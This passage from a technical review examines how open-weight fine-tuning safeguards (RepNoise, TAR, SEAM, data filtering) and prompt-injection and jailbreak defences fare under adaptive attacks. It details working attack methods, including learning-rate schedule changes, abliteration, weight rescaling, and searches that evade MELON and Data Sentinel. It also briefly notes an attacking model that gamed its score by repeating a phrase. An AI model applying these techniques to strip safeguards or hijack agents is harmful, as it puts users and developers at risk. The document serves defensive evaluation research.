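The first term preserves performance on ordinary text. The second makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The third pushes the model's activations *z* on a harmful example *x* towards random noise, and KL measures how far their distribution is from that noise. If the activations carry no information about harmful content, fine-tuning should have nothing to recover.

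Rosati and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They tested three learning rates in their main experiment and warned that higher ones could break the defence.

### Repeating the same attack

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training data, so two runs of the same attack produce different models. The RepNoise code had shuffling turned off and always chose the model's most likely next word, which made every run identical. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, kept the model, code, data, other settings and scoring the same, and ran each attack five times. The original figures fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as the same attack on Llama 2 without RepNoise.

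TAR had a similar problem, apparently by accident. Its code was set to shuffle the data, but a software library could replace the random order with a fixed one or override the random seed, which determines the order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand and ran three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack reached an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. Part of the difference may be due to TAR's training and test attacks sharing data orders.

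Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, and can use a public benchmark to choose which model to keep.

### Changes to software and settings

Qi and colleagues also replaced the original papers' fine-tuning code with a widely used program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The RepNoise code had trained the model to predict all of the text, including the questions and the filler that pads short examples to a standard length. The Hugging Face program trained it to predict only the answers. After this change, the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one, and attacks on TAR became more stable and generally more successful.

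Another fault in the RepNoise evaluation was that 75.3% of its test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and the attacker. Because both were trained on these questions, the overlap could have biased the result in either direction. When Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap, they again found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

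For TAR, they designed a new attack after investigating why some of the original ones had failed. The attacker's loss jumped during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large, and they suspected the resulting updates damaged the model. They changed only the learning-rate schedule, so that the attack began with smaller updates and slowed down later. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack consistently recovered most of the restricted knowledge. It used the same number of steps and about the same computation as one of the original attacks.

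This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. The knowledge was still in the model, but TAR had made it difficult to recover with particular optimiser settings. The re-test is also a good example of an adaptive test, because the re-testers found the weakness by studying the defence instead of trying settings at random.

Qi and colleagues also confirmed the original finding that parameter-efficient fine-tuning largely defeats TAR. They argue that a security evaluation should emphasise this failure, even though only two of the 28 test attackers in the version of the paper they examined used parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

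### Prompt format and scoring

Even without a fine-tuning attack, the first public version of TAR's biosecurity model revealed some supposedly forgotten knowledge when questions were asked in a slightly different way. The original WMDP test asks each question in a plain format and compares the scores the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The model got 24.0% right on this test, about the same as guessing. Adding a marker at the start of the text raised this to 39.8%. With Llama 3's usual conversation format, accuracy was 35.4% when measured by letter scores, but over 45% when human readers or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the answer from the model's full reply.

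TAR's developers released a corrected version after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The developers had found biology texts in the retain set, the harmless text used in TAR's training, and training on those texts had worked against the safeguard. The corrected model scored between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues graded by answer letter, and grading its full replies did not raise the score sharply either.

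### Side effects

The correction also made the model much worse at answering harmless biology questions. With GPT-4o's help, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 simple questions, such as what microbiology is, and the corrected model often replied with gibberish. They measured this using perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 8B | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
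|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % solved | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench), % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI), % | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity on harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

For every measure except perplexity, the table gives the better result from two prompt formats, so a poor choice of format cannot easily explain the losses. MMLU, the general knowledge test in the original paper, did not detect most of the damage. A model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a coherent solution to a school mathematics problem. TAR also weakened the model's existing refusal training, perhaps because the model forgot part of it during the new training.

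### Did the models forget anything?

If a model has lost some knowledge, fine-tuning it on unrelated text should not bring that knowledge back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They also fine-tuned TAR's corrected model on the retain set, and it recovered much of its WMDP accuracy.

The RepNoise result is clearer, because TAR's retain set once contained biology texts by mistake. Even so, both results suggest that the safeguards hid information instead of removing it. Developers who claim unlearning should therefore check that the WMDP score stays low with other prompts and after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

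### What the re-testers recommend

Qi and colleagues want developers to repeat every attack with several random seeds and report the worst result for the defence. They recommend well-tested attack software, a broad set of safety and capability benchmarks, and attacks designed for the particular defence. They say developers who claim that a safeguard resists any fine-tuning should vary the data, learning rate, schedule, number of steps and choice of trainable weights, or make a narrower claim if they can't test all of these.

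Qi and colleagues compare fine-tuning safeguards to burglary-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what the rating means, even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A similar claim for a model could name the permitted kinds of fine-tuning and the largest budget tested. A narrow claim like this is probably more realistic than one covering every setting, since the re-testers broke TAR by changing a schedule that its developers had already varied.

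In response to the re-test, TAR's developers asked Qi and colleagues to report results for a corrected model, and the repeated attacks and new schedule described above were tests of that version. The correction therefore fixed the model's sensitivity to prompts but not its vulnerability to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to check that they had reproduced the defences correctly, and they say that either method might still be improved or might make attacks harder.

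### TamperBench: a search for every model and attack

A few well-chosen changes can be enough to refute a claim, but not to compare many models fairly. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit for such comparisons in *TAMPERBENCH* and tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR and circuit breakers.

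They used nine attacks. Two fine-tune on harmless text, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune on harmful examples, with one of the three using examples in French. Three others, called jailbreak-tuning, also teach the model to respond to a particular jailbreak. The last is the embedding attack that Schwinn and Geisler used against circuit breakers.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose which to try next. This came to 6,720 trials across the 21 models. The search varied the learning rate and its schedule, the prompt format and the number of steps, up to 1,024. The embedding attack ran with fixed settings because it took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

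The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The most harmful attack on each of the 21 models raised its score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under their most harmful attacks. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning on harmful examples gave Llama 3 70B a score of 0.93, so the problem is not limited to small models.

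The search was broad, but it used one optimiser and a fixed amount of data for each fine-tuning attack. Hossain and colleagues tested both limits on one model. Allowing two more optimisers did not help the attacks, but increasing the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70. The main experiments used 1,350 examples, so a larger dataset might have produced somewhat higher scores.

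### What TamperBench adds about TAR

TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test with ten options per question, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. It failed to give a letter as instructed in 22% of its replies. When a language model judged the answers without requiring a letter, TAR's score rose only to 0.24, so a weaker ability to answer correctly accounted for much of the loss.

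The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which model scores harmfulness. With a different scoring model, TAR's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This reduction is much larger than the worst-case figures suggest, although averages and worst cases measure different things.

Hossain and colleagues used weights that TAR's developers had released, but do not say which version. They compare the model's loss of ability with the loss that the TAR paper reports for the biosecurity model, so they may have tested that one. If so, they measured refusal in a model trained to withhold biological knowledge rather than to keep refusing harmful requests. If they used a refusal model instead, the result fits the modest benefit that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for that version.

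In either case, the harmfulness scores have little bearing on TAR's main claim, because a model can answer a harmful request about fraud or harassment without knowing anything about biological weapons. The re-test by Qi and colleagues is much stronger evidence against the biosecurity claim because it measured WMDP accuracy after attack. TamperBench does add evidence that the safeguard weakens the model, since it found a large loss of ability on another benchmark.

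### Why an attack needs a utility constraint

A search for the most harmful model can select one that is almost useless if it sets no limit on lost ability. In one search without a limit, the harmful full fine-tuning attack that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score also reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model may have agreed to harmful requests and answered them in detail, but there was little reason to trust its answers.

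Hossain and colleagues therefore chose the most harmful trial among those that kept at least 90% of the original MMLU-Pro score. If *H(c)* is the harmfulness score for settings *c*, *U(c)* is the MMLU-Pro score after the attack, and *U*<sub>0</sub> is the score before it, they selected

$$c^* = \arg\max_c H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

For Qwen3-8B, the attacked model had to score at least about 53%, so the model that scored 18% no longer counted, however harmful its replies appeared.

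This constraint limits only the abilities lost during the attack. A defence that destroys a model's abilities before release leaves a low *U*<sub>0</sub>, so the attacker has to preserve very little. For TAR, *U*<sub>0</sub> is 0.18, and the attacker has to preserve only 90% of that, or 0.16. Testers therefore also need to report the loss that the defence itself causes, as Hossain and colleagues did.

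The limit can also make a defence look too strong, because a successful attack doesn't always have to preserve general ability, as Hossain and colleagues accept. They found that large losses on MMLU-Pro usually came with large losses in mathematics, programming and conversation, but changes in MMLU-Pro scores were not correlated with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A biosecurity evaluation should therefore measure biology separately instead of relying on a general knowledge score.

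They also optimised only for harmfulness in their search and applied the 10% limit afterwards, so an attacker who considered both from the start might find a better compromise. Relaxing the limit to 20% raised the scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. They reported results at several limits, which lets readers choose the one that fits their own threat model.

### A defence that works only against a weak attack

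Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models. None of the defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. One of the seven, Booster, estimates how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker and trains the model to reduce that benefit.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tested them against a limited form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The attacker had at most 64 steps, and 2% of the data was harmful. They found the strongest attack on each undefended model, tuned the defences against it, and then searched again for the strongest attack on each defended model. With tuned settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

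The full-strength attack still reached at least 0.82 against every defence and model in this experiment, including Booster on Qwen3-8B. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can limit the number of steps and screen out most harmful data, so Booster might be useful there. It offers little protection once people can download the weights, because the developer can no longer enforce those limits. Even under the weak attack, the benefit varied by model. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, Booster reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

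A re-test can be unfair to a defence if the re-testers implement it badly. Hossain and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking whether their versions of the defences worked in simpler experiments. Booster, for example, reduced Llama 2 7B's harmfulness after fine-tuning from 0.18 to 0.03. But they found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even with its developers' own code. RSN-Tune's failure in TamperBench is hard to interpret, since they never reproduced the effect that the stronger attacks were supposed to remove.

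### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TamperBench varies many fine-tuning settings, but an attacker with the weights does not have to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two methods that do not use gradients. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. In abliteration, the attacker edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusal. None of the nine attacks in the TamperBench experiments uses either method.

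They trained refusal versions of TAR and of SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning steps towards harmful answers are also steps away from good ordinary ones. This protects the model only if the attacker takes such steps.

Abliteration raised the attack success rate against SEAM on Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests, from 0% to 96% on another, and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench. An attack counted as successful if any of its 96 versions worked on the request. A single version chosen at random succeeded only about 5% of the time. But ten versions selected using separate requests still reached 70%, 96% and 93%, so the attack does not require a large search.

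TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM, although the attack still succeeded more often than simply asking. Kuo and colleagues tested versions they had trained themselves, with shorter simulated attacks than in the original TAR paper, and did not test TAR's biosecurity model. Prefilling had a modest effect on the 8B models, but Kuo and colleagues used only one fixed opening, which they did not try to optimise.

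*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three other open-weight models, one with a self-destructive safeguard and another whose developers had built safety into its initial training. Harmful responses increased substantially when the attacker suppressed refusal internally or combined prefilling with malicious instructions. Testers can therefore try every learning rate and schedule and still miss a family of attacks that require fewer resources.

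Kuo and colleagues propose including abliteration in a safeguard's training, and report that this reduces the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. Much of the problem would remain, because these attacks draw on harmful knowledge that the model learned before its refusal training.

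## How large an attack budget to test: Deep Ignorance and gpt-oss

Most fine-tuning safeguards try to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed the knowledge from the training data, then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 500 in TAR's default test attack. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. They assumed attackers would remove its safeguards and measured what a well-funded attacker could do with it afterwards.

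### A filter on the training data

The Deep Ignorance filter flags any document containing at least two of the 6,178 technical terms on its blocklist. A language model extracted these terms from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for unlearning. The strong filter discards every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weak filter passes flagged documents to a small classifier, which clears about half. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

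O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one, the baseline, on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They compared the filtered models with the baseline and with versions of the baseline that had circuit breakers. Some of these versions were also trained against attacks on the model's activations. They left out TAR because it was expensive and had damaged models in earlier tests.

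Deep Ignorance also corrected for shortcuts in the WMDP biosecurity questions, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. It dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The strong filter reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4% on the remaining questions and from 36.3% to 24.4%, about chance, on the second test. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only half a percentage point.

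### Where the filter held and where it gave way

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through the papers used to build the blocklist, 305 million tokens in total. These same papers had been the unseen collection in TAR's tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. RepNoise and TAR had both done badly on this kind of check, so the result is good evidence that the filter kept knowledge out of the models instead of hiding it.

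The evidence about the worst case is weaker, because each model had only four training runs, all at the same learning rate, and the main results are averages over those runs. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained a small set of added weights. One attack on the models' activations also worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, though not on the other test.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 new biology questions. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The failure matters less if attackers have to find the passage themselves, since they could just read it.

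Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. A separate experiment used small models that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than an unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to jailbreak with a series of examples.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large budget in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get than computing time, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

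### Later tests of filtering

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked two of the released models in a way the original study had not considered. Parts of a language model depend on two sets of weights only through their product. An attacker can therefore multiply one set by a constant and divide the other by the same constant. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but affects how fast it learns.

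Suppose each set is a single weight equal to 1. A small gradient step changes the product of the two weights by an amount proportional to 1² + 1² = 2. If the weights are 8 and 1/8, their product is still 1, but the same step changes it by an amount proportional to 8² + (1/8)², or about 64, which is 32 times as much. Changing the weights back to 1 and 1 would slow the learning down.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on WMDP questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs.

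| Model | Rescaling | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter | None | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter | Chosen to speed up learning | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | Chosen to slow down learning | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues describe the original resistance results as "simply artifacts of the parameterization", which goes further than this experiment can support. On the held-out questions, rescaling the filtered model closed only about nine points of a 15-point gap. They also never tried to speed up the attack on the unfiltered model, so they compare a tuned attack with an untuned one. The attack was short and used plain gradient descent, and rescaling may matter less with other optimisers. They later limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. Still, rescaling takes a single pass over some of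 the weights, so any serious test of an open-weight safeguard should include it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering gave much less resistance in their own models of up to a billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before a filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens. When they also trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, the attacker needed 2.09 million.

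These figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because the models are smaller and a model might learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them. But the attacker in this study also chose the best learning rate and schedule for each model, which O'Brien and colleagues did not report doing. Together, the later results suggest that filtering slows attackers down by an amount that depends heavily on how well they tune the attack and on what counts as success.

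### What a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on public and internal datasets while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles and kept the hardest set for testing.

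OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, its own closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by little. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks.

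Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them, and OpenAI published the weights. According to the model card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. For a claim about added risk, this error is on the cautious side. However, they may have underestimated the absolute level of risk, because they had limited data, used simple tools and did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also acknowledge that a series of releases could each add only a little to what is available and still reach a dangerous level, which comparing each release with existing models could miss.

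METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the gpt-oss paper does not report how many examples or training steps the attacks used. Readers therefore know the budget the attacker was assumed to have, but not how much of it the researchers used. If scores were still rising when they stopped, an attacker with more resources might do better.

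### Two questions about an attack

Deep Ignorance measures how much work an attack takes, and the gpt-oss study measures how bad the result is if the attack succeeds. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple measure of the second. It multiplies a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with, before and after removing its safeguards. The difference is the safety gap. Suppose a model scores 70% on WMDP before and after an attacker fine-tunes it, but its compliance rises from 5% to 95%. The product rises from 0.035 to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. In the paper's tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the gap grew with model size, since larger models had more knowledge for the safeguards to hold back. The measure is rough, because a model that complied with every request and guessed every answer would still score 0.25.

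A developer deciding whether to publish weights should usually first ask how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. If attackers who fully removed the safeguards and retrained the model would gain little they cannot already get, how long the safeguards last hardly matters. If they would gain a lot, the release depends on whether removing the safeguards takes more work than the likely attackers can manage, so the developer has to measure that work. Researchers comparing safeguards also need to measure it, because they often use models too weak to be dangerous even after safeguards are removed and the model is retrained.

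### Setting the budget

Either way, someone has to decide how hard to attack. A natural upper limit is the cost of training an equivalent model without the safeguard, since an attacker who can pay that much does not need the protected model. Testers can then state an attack's budget as a fraction of that cost. Training cost is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens, so when the attacker trains all the weights of the same model, the size cancels out:

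$$b = \frac{C_{\text{attack}}}{C_{\text{train}}} \approx \frac{\text{tokens in the attack}}{\text{tokens in pretraining}}$$

For the longest Deep Ignorance attack, *b* is 305 million tokens divided by 550 billion, or about 0.06%. Measured in processor time, it was about 0.2%, because the attack took 17 hours on two processors and training took about 15,600 processor-hours. Testers should therefore say which measure they use. An attack at 1% of the training tokens would be 18 times as long as O'Brien and colleagues' attack and would repeat the same papers about 36 times. At that point the attacker probably needs more data rather than more computing time, so a budget should limit data and computing time separately.

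An attack budget stated as a fraction of a model's cost can mislead unless it is also given in dollars. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for Deep Ignorance, so 1% of the cost of a single model would be less than $5,000. The attacker assumed in the gpt-oss study could have paid for the entire project twice and trained their own unfiltered model. No safeguard on a model this small would matter against that attacker, so the results are useful mainly if they carry over to larger models.

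It is unclear whether they do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. When they removed whole documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The fraction fell to a seven-thousandth when they removed individual words instead. That comparison did not involve an attack. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the fine-tuning needed to undo their combined defence rose fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the pretraining data rose ninefold, so the largest model took less fine-tuning to attack relative to its pretraining.

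A tester with a particular attacker in mind should base the attack budget on that attacker's money, data and skill, with the training cost as an upper limit. For a hobbyist, a few hundred steps with public software may be enough. For a company or a state, the tester should get as close to the upper limit as they can afford, and claim robustness only up to the budget they tested.

### Plotting results against budget

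Attackers have different budgets, so a result at one budget is useful only to some readers. A curve lets each reader find the result for the attacker they are worried about. The simplest way to make one is to run attacks at budgets about ten times apart and plot, for each budget *B*, the largest amount of restricted knowledge recovered by any attack using *B* or less. Plotting an undefended model under the same attacks shows how much of the recovered knowledge the safeguard had been blocking.

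A curve can also change how two defences compare. By Glarou and Jaggi's token count, their combined defence was about nine times as hard to undo as removing individual medical words from the training data. But when they continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, about 16 million tokens, the two models ended up doing about equally well on medical questions. The combined defence would therefore help mainly against attackers who can't train for that long.

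## Adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defences and on AI agents

An attacker who cannot download a model can still send it text, or leave text where the model will read it. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had replayed fixed lists of known attacks, or had run general-purpose attacks on small budgets without adapting them to the defence.

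### One loop, four kinds of attack

All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or whatever generates them, and start again.

Someone who replays a fixed list stops after step 2 and learns nothing from the failures. Nasr and colleagues ran the whole loop in four ways:

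- **Gradient search.** They used GCG against only one defence, because gradient methods are still unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This is the method they used against circuit breakers. The attacking model gets up to five tries per session and sees the system's reply and a score after each one. It had no safety training, and it received the methods section of the paper that described each defence.
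- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. With only a yes or no for each attempt, the search could not tell which failures had come close. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and described its own attacks as relatively simple. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the benchmark simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. It places the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as the body of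 an email. A program then checks the simulated environment, for example to see whether the agent sent money, so no language model has to judge the result. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios and left out the bank, which they considered less realistic.

### Protective prompts and training

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as the contents of an email, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

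The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it comes from MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting had hardly any effect even before the attacker adapted. The fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

A third prompting defence, RPO, uses known jailbreaks to optimise a protective prompt. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

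MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised this to 96%. The training slowed the attacker, but the median successful attack still took only 37 queries, compared with 14 on the ordinary Llama model from which MetaSecAlign was made. StruQ, another trained defence, was meant to stop a model obeying instructions in its data, but the reinforcement-learning attack made the model print a chosen phrase in every case. Nasr and colleagues compare these two defences and a third trained defence, circuit breakers, to image classifiers whose developers trained them on fixed or weak attacks.

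### Filters

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters and let the attacker see each filter's verdict and confidence score. The table gives percentages for the filters and the other defences they attacked with the search in the same scenarios. The second column is for the whole benchmark without any attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
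|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters on Gemini, at 71%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its robustness may come from blocking too much. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, which a filter can't block without blocking a lot of genuine text.

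The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who used only that attack could have reported a perfect score for a filter that did nothing. PromptGuard did almost nothing against the search, which succeeded 75% of the time with or without it. The search succeeded 81% of the time with Protect AI's filter, but this does not mean that the filter made the model weaker, because Nasr and colleagues left out some impossible attack goals when they calculated its results.

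### How much knowledge of the design adds

The last group of defences depends on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably hijacked the model. The reinforcement-learning attack redefined the user's task so that the model repeated the key and still did the attacker's task. Its accuracy was over 80%, about the same as on an undefended model.

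MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text rather than the user.

Nasr and colleagues used a search to find attacks on MELON, running on Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. Without information about MELON's design, the search reached 76%, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the real run. With that information, it quickly found texts designed to behave differently in the two runs and reached 95%.

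On these figures, searching added 53 percentage points to the attack's success rate, and knowing the design added another 19, or about 15 of the 80 scenarios. This split is rough because results varied a lot between runs of the search, and each scenario had only one run. Even so, keeping MELON's design secret would have protected it in fewer than a quarter of the scenarios. The informed attack failed in only 5% of scenarios, so a developer who tested without that knowledge would have overstated MELON's robustness nearly fivefold.

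### Search compared with people

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in all 29. People also needed fewer queries before their first success.

This comparison set one run of the search against, often, hundreds of people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search would probably have done better with several independent runs. But the people's collective result matters more to a developer, because a public product also faces many attackers at once.

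The share of submissions that succeeded is a much worse guide to robustness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 29% without it. The defence probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. Entrants could submit as often as they liked, and the rules rewarded them for shortening an injection that already worked.

### How far the twelve results go

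For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and mostly kept the benchmark the defence's developers had used. A success rate on HarmBench therefore cannot be compared with one on AgentDojo. Like those in the 2020 re-tests of image classifiers, the defences were also not a random sample.

The researchers put no limit on computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are therefore less useful to a company that wants to know how many attackers a filter would deter, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated ones. But the search attack often needed few queries, with a median of 13 to 110 per successful attack, depending on the model and defence. The reinforcement-learning attack is harder to judge because it started from a model that outsiders cannot obtain.

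Automated scores could also be misleading. In the StruQ test, the attacking model found that it could raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

At least one later defence has done better against a similar search. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a method that tries to work out what caused each tool call. Its developers adapted the attack pipeline from Nasr and colleagues and ran it on 61 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama, and raising its budget on Gemini from 200 to 500 queries did not improve the result. This is promising for the defence, but the same team built it and adapted the attack.

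### White-box attacks on small agents

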